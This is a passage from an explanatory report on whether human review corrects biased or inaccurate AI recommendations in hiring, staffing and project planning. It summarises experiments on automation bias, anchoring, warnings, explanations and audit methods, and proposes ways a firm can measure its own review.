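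The researchers measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. When the task was to choose between fixed options, such as whether to interview someone, this second gap was 0.27. An employer that tests only whether an AI improves its managers' decisions could therefore miss that the AI would decide better alone.

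The result depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. One experiment used the same procedure and equally accurate AI systems for different tasks, including these two.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who were bad at detecting fake reviews lowered the AI's accuracy, while people who were good at classifying birds improved it. The same pattern held across the 106 experiments, where combining people with AI beat either alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement. Dell'Acqua's recruiters fit this explanation, since they were less accurate than the AI with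 85% accuracy and made its results worse.

Most of these experiments involved older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) looked only at generative AI, which includes modern language models, and drew on 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The 0.35 figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone.

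The newer analysis is less encouraging about skilled reviewers. People working with AI beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was better at the task, but not when the people were better. If that holds up, being better than the AI may no longer be enough for a manager to gain much from using it. However, AI agents selected the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage.

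Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled a different part of the task. In hiring, for example, the AI might assess the written applications and a manager the interviews. The experiments that divided the work also differed from the rest in other ways, so the division of labour may not explain the better results. But that explanation fits the trial in Colorado, where child protection teams had heard the new allegation, which was not given to the algorithm.

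Neither analysis measured fairness between groups. Their performance measures included accuracy, speed and quality, and an average loss on those doesn't show whether reviewers widened or narrowed a disparity. The Jobindex recruiters chose a more gender-balanced group than the AI's top picks, but nobody knows whether they also chose better candidates.

People may also get better at using AI if they learn how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the 74 papers behind the 2024 results, finds that combining feedback on outcomes with explanations of the AI's advice looks promising. Managers rarely get such feedback in hiring, but a manager who corrects an estimate of a project's length eventually finds out how long the project took.

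## Automated advice in project planning and staffing

This feedback should make project planning one of the easier places to learn whether human review corrects biased recommendations, but hardly anyone has tried. No experiment seems to have given project managers a forecast with a known historical bias and measured how much of the bias remained after their review. APM's *AI vs human intuition*, a blog post from a professional body for project managers, nevertheless recommends that a person approve key AI-influenced recommendations, on the grounds that this improves performance, fairness and trust.

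### What a model learns from project records

AI tools forecast how long a task will take and what it will cost, rate the risk of delay, and suggest who should do the work. Some do several of these. *Can Large-Language Models Replace Humans in Agile Effort Estimation?* (2024) describes a chatbot called Alfred that estimates task durations for project managers, labels each estimate as low, medium or high confidence, and recommends whom to assign.

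A forecasting model should learn from how long past work took, but many records contain only people's estimates. The Shape of Code's *Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research* (2026) points out that estimates are much more common than actual durations in public data on software tasks. The blog post adds that some researchers train a model on people's estimates and then grade it on how closely it matches other people's estimates.

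*Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models* (Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on work items from 16 software projects. The models estimated each item in story points, which rate the effort an item needs relative to others in the same project, and were scored on how well their estimates correlated with the points people had assigned. Without any examples from a project, they scored higher than an older kind of model trained on 80% of that project's data. Using them could save a team a long meeting. But if the team always underrates testing work, a model that also underrates it will score better than one that rates it correctly.

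Even a firm that records actual durations may leave out the projects it cancelled. Up to a third of business projects are never completed, according to a 2021 industry report cited in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Better Way to Avoid Project Delays*. Suppose a firm starts 30 similar projects. Twenty finish after an average of 14 weeks, and the firm cancels the other ten when they are still unfinished at 20 weeks. If all 30 had been completed, they would have averaged at least 16 weeks. A model trained to rate risk on the finished projects alone would have no examples of cancellation. Leaving out cancelled projects distorts the data less if the firm cancels them early for reasons unrelated to their progress.

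A model trained on older projects can also overestimate how long new ones will take if AI coding tools have since made the work faster. *Hybrid intelligence effort for software effort estimation in LLM*, which reports an experiment with 22 developers and 110 tasks, argues that AI-assisted coding shifts people's effort towards supervising and checking, so story points may no longer reflect the work involved.

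Staffing recommendations depend on people's work records, which partly reflect who got the good assignments. Suppose 60% of the people on a firm's flagship projects earn a top rating, compared with 30% of equally able people on routine maintenance. If 70% of the men and 40% of the women work on flagship projects and the rest do routine maintenance, 51% of the men and 42% of the women will have top ratings. A tool that recommends top-rated people for the next flagship project will favour men, and their new ratings will strengthen the pattern.

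In this example, every rating may accurately describe what the person did, unlike the retail chain's ratings of women's potential, which were themselves unfair. A manager who checks the files will find real achievements behind the recommendation, and will see the bias only by asking who had the chance to achieve them. Alevizos, Georgousis and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Inclusiveness of Artificial Intelligence Software in Enhancing Project Management Efficiency*, suggest that language models could allocate tasks fairly by considering people's strengths and preferences. Their paper is a general review and provides no evidence on whether managers would notice an unfair allocation.

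### A 10-week forecast for 14 weeks of work

Suppose a certain kind of project usually takes 14 weeks, but the firm trains its model on the original plans, which allowed 10. The model forecasts 10 weeks for the next project. The manager looks up how long past projects took, moves halfway from the forecast towards that record, and settles on 12:

plan = forecast + *k* × (record − forecast) = 10 + 0.5 × (14 − 10) = 12

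Here *k* is the share of the distance that the manager moves. The manager has removed half of the bias, which counts as a correction, but the project will probably still run two weeks over. If the manager would have planned 13 weeks without the AI, the software has made the plan worse. If the firm then adds the 12-week plan to its training data, instead of the 14 weeks the project took, the next forecast will also be too short. If the firm had kept only its plans, and no record of how long projects took, the manager would not have had the 14-week figure to move towards.

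Moving about halfway is realistic, although the evidence is indirect because it comes from a study that involved no AI. In *How to Improve the Accuracy of Project Schedules?* (Lorko, Servátka and Zhang, 2019), 29 people estimated how long they would need for a set of number puzzles. After learning that earlier participants had taken 1,093 seconds on average, they raised their average estimate from 456 seconds to 814, about 56% of the way. A manager who adjusted by the same proportion would plan for 12.2 weeks. But these people were revising their own estimates, and a manager may find it easier or harder to move away from an AI's forecast.

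People without such a record may anchor on the first number they see, though the evidence for this is also indirect. In *Anchoring in Project Duration Estimation* (2019), the same three researchers paid 93 people to estimate how long they would take to judge 400 comparisons between numbers, and then to do the task. Before the first of three rounds, the researchers asked some whether it would take more or less than 3 minutes, and others whether more or less than 20.

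| | Asked about 3 minutes | Not asked | Asked about 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate, first round | 393 seconds | 577 | 868 |
| Actual time, first round | 751 seconds | 741 | 791 |
| Estimate, third round | 520 seconds | 608 | 775 |
| Actual time, third round | 631 seconds | 612 | 659 |

The anchors changed the estimates but had no detectable effect on how fast people worked. Two rounds of experience narrowed the gap between the anchored groups' estimates but didn't close it, even though each person was estimating the same simple task again. The researchers had removed all clocks and didn't tell participants how long a round had taken.

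An initial number can bias professionals' estimates too. In *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen (2018) asked developers how many lines of code per hour they had written on their last project. They first asked some developers whether the figure was more than 1, and others whether it was less than 200. The researchers compared trained and untrained developers in four countries. Untrained developers gave an average answer of 19 lines after the first question and 93 after the second. A manager who believed the higher figure would plan for a far shorter project. Among developers who had just attended a workshop on such biases, the averages were 13 and 38. The researchers did not assign the workshop at random, so the developers who attended may have differed in other ways.

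### The agile teams experiment

*Cognitive Offloading in Agile Teams* (Caraeni, Shick and Lan, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test. Agile teams plan their work in short periods called sprints. At Vierra Digital, an agency with 35 to 50 staff, three teams each built the same landing page for a client in three two-week sprints. Each team had a product owner, a Scrum master to run the process and four developers, with an average of 3.2 years' agile experience.

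One team had to carry out a plan made entirely by Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic language model, which listed the tasks, estimated the effort and flagged the risks. A second team planned without AI. For the third team, Claude drafted the task list, a forecast of the team's pace and a list of risks. The team then checked the estimates and held a compulsory session to write down its assumptions and any risks Claude had missed.

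Caraeni and colleagues measured risk assessment with a "risk capture rate", the number of risks a team had documented divided by the number that materialised. Their measures of planning quality included forecast error and the share of work the team had to redo. They also timed each team's recovery after the client asked for a custom animation library instead of the planned one partway through the second sprint.

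| | AI plan, no review | People alone | AI plan with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning time | 0.38 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Total completion time | 78.5 hours | 91 hours | 82 hours |
| Forecast error | 8.3% | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Work redone | 14.2% | 9.1% | 8.6% |
| Risks documented | 4 | 11 | 13 |
| Risk capture rate | 36.4% | 78.6% | 86.7% |
| Recovery from the client's change | 6.5 hours | 3.8 hours | 3.2 hours |

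One mistake accounts for much of the difference in rework. Claude chose a styling framework that clashed with a component library the client required. The team that had no say in its plan discovered the clash when integration was 60% complete and spent 7.2 hours fixing it. The team without AI had foreseen the problem and set aside 1.5 hours to check for it. The reviewing team caught it too, and found old styling code in the client's template that neither other team had listed as a risk. The client, who did not know how any of the teams had planned, preferred the reviewing team's page.

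These results favour human review, but each method had only one team, so the difference could come from the teams rather than the methods. Caraeni and colleagues treat the three sprints as separate observations in their significance tests and call the results preliminary. The *t* value of 4.12 they report for rework also looks wrong, because a paired test on their published sprint figures gives about 1.6, which is far from significant.

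They also designed the review procedure after analysing how the first two teams had done on the same project, so they knew what kind of risk an AI plan would miss. A firm starting a new project wouldn't know that. And because the compulsory session was combined with checking Claude's plan, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

The risk capture rates are hard to compare because each team's rate is based on a different number of risks. The team with the unreviewed plan failed to foresee 7 of 11 risks, the team without AI 3 of 14, and the reviewing team 2 of 15. In the paper's breakdown by type of risk, the reviewing team scores 100% in all four categories, which contradicts its overall rate of 86.7%.

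The experiment by Caraeni and colleagues didn't test for automation bias, although they discuss their findings in those terms. The team with the unreviewed plan couldn't reject any of it, so its problems show what Claude missed, not whether people defer to Claude. The researchers also didn't introduce a historical bias. They didn't report whether the forecasts were too long or too short, so the reviewing team's smaller forecast error could mean that its members corrected an optimistic plan, a pessimistic one or neither.

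### Other people who worked with AI estimates

AI tools can overestimate how long work will take. *Can Large-Language Models Replace Humans in Agile Effort Estimation?* reports an experiment in which 39 senior students, most of whom already worked as developers, estimated and built new features for a temperature-monitoring system in teams of three. Teams that used GitLab Duo, an AI assistant, got an average estimate of 13.5 hours per feature, while teams that used conventional methods estimated 3.4 hours. Both groups took about two hours per feature. Two teams that gave the assistant almost the same request for one feature got estimates of 11 and 32 hours.

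The teams could reword their requests but couldn't overrule the AI, so this experiment did not test human review either. Its accuracy figures, like many firms' records, leave out features that a team failed to finish or got wrong. The teams had only two sessions of about two hours, so the longest features were probably the most likely to be left out.

In *An LLM-based multi-agent framework for agile effort estimation* (2025), people could disagree with the AI. Three developers and two AI agents gave separate estimates for a feature, discussed the differences and estimated again until they agreed. Of the 12 participants surveyed, two thirds said the AI helped them reach consensus efficiently, and more than half said they would trust its estimates. But a group that deferred to the AI would also reach consensus quickly, and the researchers did not measure whether the AI had changed people's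 estimates or made them more accurate.

For the thesis *Understanding project managers' behaviour when using artificial intelligence for project control*, Kockum (2025) interviewed 22 project managers who had used AI to monitor projects. Kockum proposes a "Wait Effect" to explain why managers who use AI persist with a troubled project, and an "Override AI bias" to explain why they pull back from one. The thesis links both to factors such as how unusual the project is and whether the AI explains its output. Unlike the experiments, the study draws on experienced managers' accounts of their own work, but interviews can't establish how often either pattern occurs or whether the managers were right to override the AI.

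*Who's Steering Whom, and in which Direction?* compares the decisions of 37 top managers with an AI's answers to the same cases and finds systematic differences. It does not show what the managers would have decided if they had seen the AI's advice.

There is little direct evidence on automated advice in project planning and staffing, and results from other fields may not apply. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own work. Many of the other studies used online workers with no stake in the result. A project manager who has to deliver on the date they approve has a large stake, but may still accept the forecast when busy.

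### What a late project reveals

When a project planned for 12 weeks takes 14, the manager can see that the plan was too short. After several late projects, the manager could learn to add four weeks to the AI's forecast instead of two, and the firm could retrain the model on the actual durations. Managers get no such feedback on rejected job applicants, because they never see how those people would have done the job.

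However, managers have to wait at least until a project ends to learn from it. If a project takes three months, a manager who approves a similar plan every two weeks will have approved six more before it finishes. On larger projects, the planners may leave before the project ends. MIT Sloan Management Review gives the example of Berlin Brandenburg Airport, which took 14 years to build instead of the estimated five.

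When the delay comes, people may not connect it with the forecast. In their anchoring paper, Lorko and colleagues point out that firms often attribute delays to causes other than a poor estimate, and that many planners never get detailed figures on the hours a task took. People can usually find another explanation, such as a late supplier or a client who changed their mind. Sometimes that explanation is correct, and a single late project isn't enough evidence to tell.

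The manager may also blame the team. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a review of earlier research, reports that project managers often anchor on low initial estimates and then overestimate how productive their developers are, which puts the developers under pressure to catch up. A team that needs 14 weeks for a project forecast to take 12 looks slow. If its members get lower ratings for this, the forecasting model's error will enter the records that a staffing tool learns from.

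Overestimates are harder to notice than underestimates. If the AI had forecast 18 weeks, the team might have used all 18, and the manager would have seen a project finish on time. In their paper on project schedules, Lorko and colleagues suggest that teams can use up spare time so that nobody detects the overestimate.

Managers get even less feedback on staffing recommendations. They never find out how an equally able woman who stayed on maintenance work would have done on the flagship project, just as they never find out how rejected applicants would have done in the job.

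## Whether training, explanations or new procedures make review work

Managers rarely learn how the people they passed over would have done, so experience alone is unlikely to teach them to correct a biased AI. Training, explanations or new procedures might help, depending on why review fails. If people are poor at judging an algorithm's output in any circumstances, as Green argues, better instructions will change little. If review fails because managers see the advice too early, have too little time or check the wrong cases, a firm can improve it by reorganizing the work. Most of the relevant experiments provide only partial evidence on this, because researchers counted mistakes without checking whether they affected one group more than another.

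### Training and warnings

In Skitka's flight simulator study, training that explained the two kinds of automation error led students to follow fewer wrong instructions from the aid. It didn't help them catch events the aid missed, although they were taught to watch the gauges even when the aid was silent. A manager with similar training might reject more bad recommendations but still not look for the candidates the AI left out.

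In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested a warning in a hiring task. Ninety-three people, mostly psychology students, picked five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's fit. The researchers planted three errors per job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it didn't recognise an academic title. Participants could find the errors only by opening the applicants' detailed pages.

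One group read a warning that similar systems had made errors, with an instruction to check all the relevant information. They checked more than people given basic instructions and rated their decisions more highly. Across all participants, people who opened more of the detailed pages and spent more time on them chose more of the suitable applicants, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.49. But conscientious people may both check more and choose better, so these correlations don't show that the warning improved choices. The study measured the quality of the choices but did not measure bias against a group.

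Warnings about bias itself have a weaker record. In the European Commission's experiment, professionals who were warned still followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. In the University of Washington experiment, taking an implicit association test didn't measurably reduce the AI's influence.

Practice with a system's errors may work better than warnings about them. Kupfer and colleagues cite experiments on industrial process control in which people who had encountered a system's errors during training relied on it less afterwards. A firm could create practice files for pairs of equally good candidates, lower one candidate's score in each pair, and tell managers which scores it had changed after they reviewed the files.

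### Making reviewers accountable

A manager who expects to answer for a decision has a reason to check it. In a flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), cited by Kupfer and colleagues, people showed less automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But when Mosier and colleagues made professional pilots accountable, the pilots' performance did not change significantly. Pilots who said they felt accountable did better, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

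In Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment, another group was told that EU privacy law obliged them to verify the dashboard's ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to explain their reasoning. They rated a sense of responsibility higher as a reason for checking than people with basic instructions did (3.50 versus 2.64 out of 5), but their recorded clicks and time showed no more checking. Perhaps the warning worked better because it gave people reason to think there was something to find.

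What managers have to answer for also matters. Gaube and colleagues point out that productivity targets can reward people for accepting an AI's output quickly. A manager judged on how well new hires perform may be content with a biased shortlist if the people on it are good. To give managers a reason to correct bias, a firm would have to judge them on how their decisions treat different groups, but a few hires a year are too few to judge a manager fairly. None of these accountability experiments measured bias against a group.

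Adding reviewers can make each of them feel less accountable. Gaube and colleagues applied their template for planning oversight to a hiring system and found a risk that two people formally responsible for oversight would each leave it to the other.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

If managers are drawn towards the first answer they see, a firm could make them record their own judgement before showing them the AI's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this with invented criminal cases in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. The supposed AI was right about the first two defendants and wrong about the third. Half the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's verdict, and the other half saw the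 verdict first.

On the third case, 66% of those who judged first gave the right answer, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the wrong advice. Those who judged first then saw the advice and could confirm or change their answer. At this step, only 43% of them were right, compared with 34% of those who had seen the advice first. That difference was not statistically significant.

Few people accepted the AI's wrong verdict outright. Of the 74 who judged before seeing its advice, 49 were right at first. After seeing it, 32 were right, ten agreed with the AI and 32 chose "medium". The wrong advice seems to have made people less sure of a correct judgement without persuading them of the opposite. A recruiter might similarly move a good candidate from "interview" to "maybe", and the candidate could then miss out on the job.

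The second experiment, with 260 people and nine clearer cases, had much the same result. People who judged first were more accurate before they saw the wrong advice, but afterwards only 31% got all three misleading cases right, compared with 30% of those who saw the advice first.

Other experiments give more support to deciding first. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which people had to identify and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. When the advice was wrong, people who decided before seeing it did better and followed it less than those who saw it before deciding, though they still followed some of it. In an experiment by Green and Chen, people predicting whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again were most accurate when they made one estimate before seeing the algorithm's and another after. All of these studies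 measured accuracy. Deciding first could even strengthen a prejudiced manager's bias by committing the manager to a biased first choice.

Agudo and colleagues suggest letting the person decide, using the AI as a second opinion, and having someone else settle the disagreements. This arrangement would stop the reviewer from quietly giving up a good judgement, but they did not test it.

### Explanations

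Explanations are supposed to show reviewers when an AI has relied on a bad reason. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), which surveys experiments on AI advice, reports that explanations have often failed to help people judge when to rely on an AI, and that many studies found they made people worse at it. Explanations can make an AI seem more useful and make people more confident without improving people's decisions.

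An explanation is most useful when it lets someone check the answer. If an AI draws its route through a maze, anyone can follow the line and see whether it reaches the exit. Hiring explanations are harder to check. If an AI explains a low score by citing "little leadership experience", the manager can check that against the résumé. But the résumé doesn't show whether leadership experience should count so heavily, or whether past managers gave women fewer chances to lead.

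Explanations can also change whom people favour without making decisions fairer. In the European Commission's experiment, which did measure bias, the nationality grades shifted choices towards Germans. The professionals evidently didn't ignore nationality after seeing that it had affected the recommendation.

Kupfer and colleagues also varied how much detail the dashboard showed. Some participants saw a single percentage for each applicant, while others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. People who saw only the percentage spent less time on the overview page, and Kupfer and colleagues recommend showing more detail. But nobody could find the planted errors on the overview page, so extra time there may not have helped.

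### Showing how uncertain the AI is

A score of 7 out of 10 may look more exact than it is. If the screen also showed that the true figure could easily be 5 or 9, a manager might rely on the score less and spend more time on the uncertain cases.

Despite its title, the admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues did not test whether showing officers the uncertainty in AI scores improves their review. Officers never saw how certain a score was or that the two models disagreed. The two scores differed by about 1.5 points on average, and the models disagreed most often about applicants in the middle of the scale.

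Lee and colleagues can't tell why the scores had so little influence. Officers may have given them little weight, or may have relied on them while allowing for small errors. In the second case, officers would already have assumed the uncertainty they were warned about. The university also presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, so officers may have taken it less seriously than a recommendation to admit or reject.

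Even an accurate measure of uncertainty can miss historical bias. Suppose past managers rated women 10 points too low, and a model predicts a rating of 60 for a woman, with a likely range of 55 to 65. The range may correctly describe the rating those managers would have given her, but a fair rating would be 70, which is outside the range. Showing the range would make the biased score look more trustworthy.

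### Correcting the model first

A firm that knows its model is biased can try to fix the model before asking managers to correct for the bias. People's tendency to follow advice then helps, because reviewers pass on less bias when the model is less biased.

Suppose managers' final decisions fall halfway between their own judgement and the AI's recommendations. If managers alone would produce a gap of 4 percentage points between men and women, and the AI's gap is 20, the final gap is 12. Cutting the AI's gap to 6 reduces the final gap to 5, even if the managers' own judgement stays the same.

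A better model can't remove the managers' own 4-point gap, just as the fair AI in the Commission's experiment didn't remove German professionals' bias against Italians. The firm also has to measure its model's bias before correcting it, because not every model is biased against women.

### Recording decisions and monitoring results

Gaube and colleagues recommend keeping audit logs and recording the reasons for decisions. In hiring, a log of overrides could reveal a pattern that no single file shows. The firm could then investigate if, for example, managers kept rejecting recommended women as "not a good fit" but rarely used the phrase for men.

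A log that records only overrides leaves out the cases where the manager accepted a biased recommendation. The firm therefore needs to record every recommendation, including those for people whose cases never reached the manager. Asking for reasons only when managers override makes accepting easier than overriding, and people correct fewer AI mistakes when correcting them takes extra work. A firm could avoid this by also asking for reasons in a random sample of the cases where managers agreed with the AI.

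Written reasons are limited evidence of why a manager made a decision, because people may not know how much the AI influenced them. A manager may sincerely write that a candidate lacked experience, even though they only looked for a weakness because the AI gave the candidate a low score.

Outcome monitoring avoids this problem because it compares what happened to each group. If women's selection rate is 95% of men's in the AI's recommendations but 75% in the final decisions, bias is probably entering during review. If the ratio is 70% at both stages, the firm should look at the model and at why managers aren't correcting its recommendations. Gaube and colleagues assign this work to people who can retrain the system or change how staff use it.

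Monitoring finds a problem only after people have lost opportunities. A target for the selection ratio can also tempt managers to choose women at random until they meet it, so the firm should check how well the people selected perform as well as the ratio.

### Sending the most suspect cases to review

Reviewers may not know which cases need their attention. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova (2024) in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. In targeted review, software picks out suspect decisions so that people can spend longer on each one.

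*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes a way to choose these cases. The software scores each applicant twice, once as they are and once with the markers for sex, race and age set to those of an advantaged group. Barach counts a rejected applicant as harmed if the second score was high enough to advance. In one example, an applicant scored 28.1 and was rejected, but would have scored 66.3 and advanced with the markers changed.

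Barach reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions whose scores changed most would find 55% of the harmed applicants. Choosing the same number of cases by group membership, or at random, would find 6%. But the main test used census records instead of job applications. Barach trained a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 and treated a positive prediction as advancing to the next stage. No human reviewers took part, so the 55% is the share of harmed people whose files would reach a reviewer, not the share a reviewer would help.

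The test covered 14,653 people, of whom about 132 counted as harmed. Reviewing 5% of the decisions would mean opening about 733 files to find 73 harmed people, or one for every ten files. The first 1% of files would contain half of the harmed people, but finding 80% of them would require reviewing 34% of all decisions.

A firm could do better using the same two scores for each person. It could list the rejected people who would have advanced with the markers changed. That list would cover only 0.9% of decisions and, by Barach's definition, include every harmed person. The 55% is lower because Barach ranked people by how much their scores changed, whether or not the change affected the decision.

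This also means the test can't show whether the method finds harm that the definition misses. The model used sex, race and age directly, which made them easy to change. If a hiring tool has no gender field but marks down applicants for attending a women's college or taking a career break, the firm has to identify those proxies before the method can test them. Barach acknowledges that the method misses any proxy it is not given, and that apparently fair features such as education and working hours can carry bias.

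Correcting only the harmed cases would leave a large disparity. Women's selection rate in the test was 0.078 times men's. Even if all 132 harmed people were women and reviewers advanced every one, the ratio would rise only to about 0.22. Barach reports a ratio of 0.449 after changing every decision that the markers had affected. But those changes would also mean rejecting many people whom the model had advanced, and the share of people advanced would fall from 12.8% to about 6.6%. Much of the rise in the ratio therefore comes from advancing fewer men.

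A simpler approach is to review borderline cases. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, some of the people who checked an AI's marking preferred this to checking everything. In Barach's test, closeness to the cut-off was a fairly good guide to whether the markers had changed a decision. Ranking decisions by closeness put a changed decision above an unchanged one 88% of the time, compared with 96% for ranking by the size of the change in score. However, a borderline score can be fair, and someone the model has marked down heavily may be far from the cut-off.

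Reviewers should therefore also check some files at random. If they find unfair rejections among the files that the software rated as safe, the firm knows its targeting is missing some cases.

### Cost and delay

Managers may object that these measures use up the time an AI is supposed to save. To judge every application before seeing the recommendation, they have to read them all. Asking them for reasons slows them down further, and a second reviewer can keep a candidate waiting.

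Reviewing a sample of recommendations carefully doesn't have to take longer than glancing at all of them. If a firm has 5,000 applications and its staff spend 15 seconds on each recommendation, review takes about 21 hours. In the same time, they could spend five minutes on each of 250 applications, or 5% of the total. Whether that is better depends on how well the firm chooses the 250.

The firm can also use the slower procedures on a sample of applications. Managers could judge one in ten before seeing the AI's advice, which would provide a regular check without doubling their work. A firm that never measures how well its review works still pays for its managers' time and may lose good candidates without knowing it. It also can't tell whether to improve the review, reduce it or stop using the AI.

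### How a firm can test its own review

To test whether managers' review works, a firm needs to know what they would have decided without the AI. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) uses models to measure reliance in each case as the difference between a person's decisions with and without AI support. A firm can make this comparison by recording each manager's first judgement, the AI's recommendation and the final decision. It can also record each applicant's group and, later, the performance of those it hired.

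The invented results below are for 200 men and 200 women who are equally qualified.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's first judgement: select | 104 | 96 |
| AI's recommendation: select | 120 | 80 |
| Final decision: select | 118 | 82 |
| Manager first said no, AI said yes | 40 | 20 |
| Of these, manager switched to yes | 20 | 4 |
| Manager first said yes, AI said no | 24 | 36 |
| Of these, manager switched to no | 6 | 18 |

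In their first judgements, before they saw the AI's advice, the managers had a gap between men and women of only 4 percentage points. After they saw it, the gap was 18 points. An override log would make the review look like a modest success, because the managers overrode the AI in 72 of the 400 cases (18%) and slightly reduced its gap.

The last four rows show selective adherence. When the AI supported a candidate the managers had rejected, they changed their minds for half of the men but only a fifth of the women. When it opposed a candidate they had chosen, they dropped half of the women but only a quarter of the men. Because managers switched at different rates for men and women, the firm would need to deal with how they use the advice as well as fix the model.

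Asking managers for a first judgement may change what they do, for example by making them more careful or more committed to their original choice. The firm could check for this by hiding the AI's advice from managers for a random selection of vacancies, while still recording that advice. The trial in Colorado similarly withheld scores at random. Ideally, the firm would start before managers could have absorbed the tool's bias.

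The firm can also plant test cases, as Kupfer and colleagues did. It can include fictional applications, some with deliberately lowered scores and some with unaltered ones, and count how often managers catch the unfair scores and how often they object to fair ones. It would have to remove the fictional applicants before they affected real applicants' chances.

If a firm can't withhold the AI's advice, it can adapt Lee and colleagues' method. It would build two models that are about equally accurate, randomly show managers the score from one of them, and look at the candidates on whom the models disagree:

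influence of the score = selection rate when managers see the higher score − selection rate when they see the lower score

If managers select 40% of these candidates when they see the higher score and 30% when they see the lower one, the score's influence is 10 percentage points. The firm can run this test without knowing who deserved to be hired, but the test measures only whether the score changes decisions. A manager who checks every score carefully and one who never looks at them could both get a result of zero. The firm should test only models it would be willing to use on everyone, since knowingly showing managers a biased score could lose someone a job.
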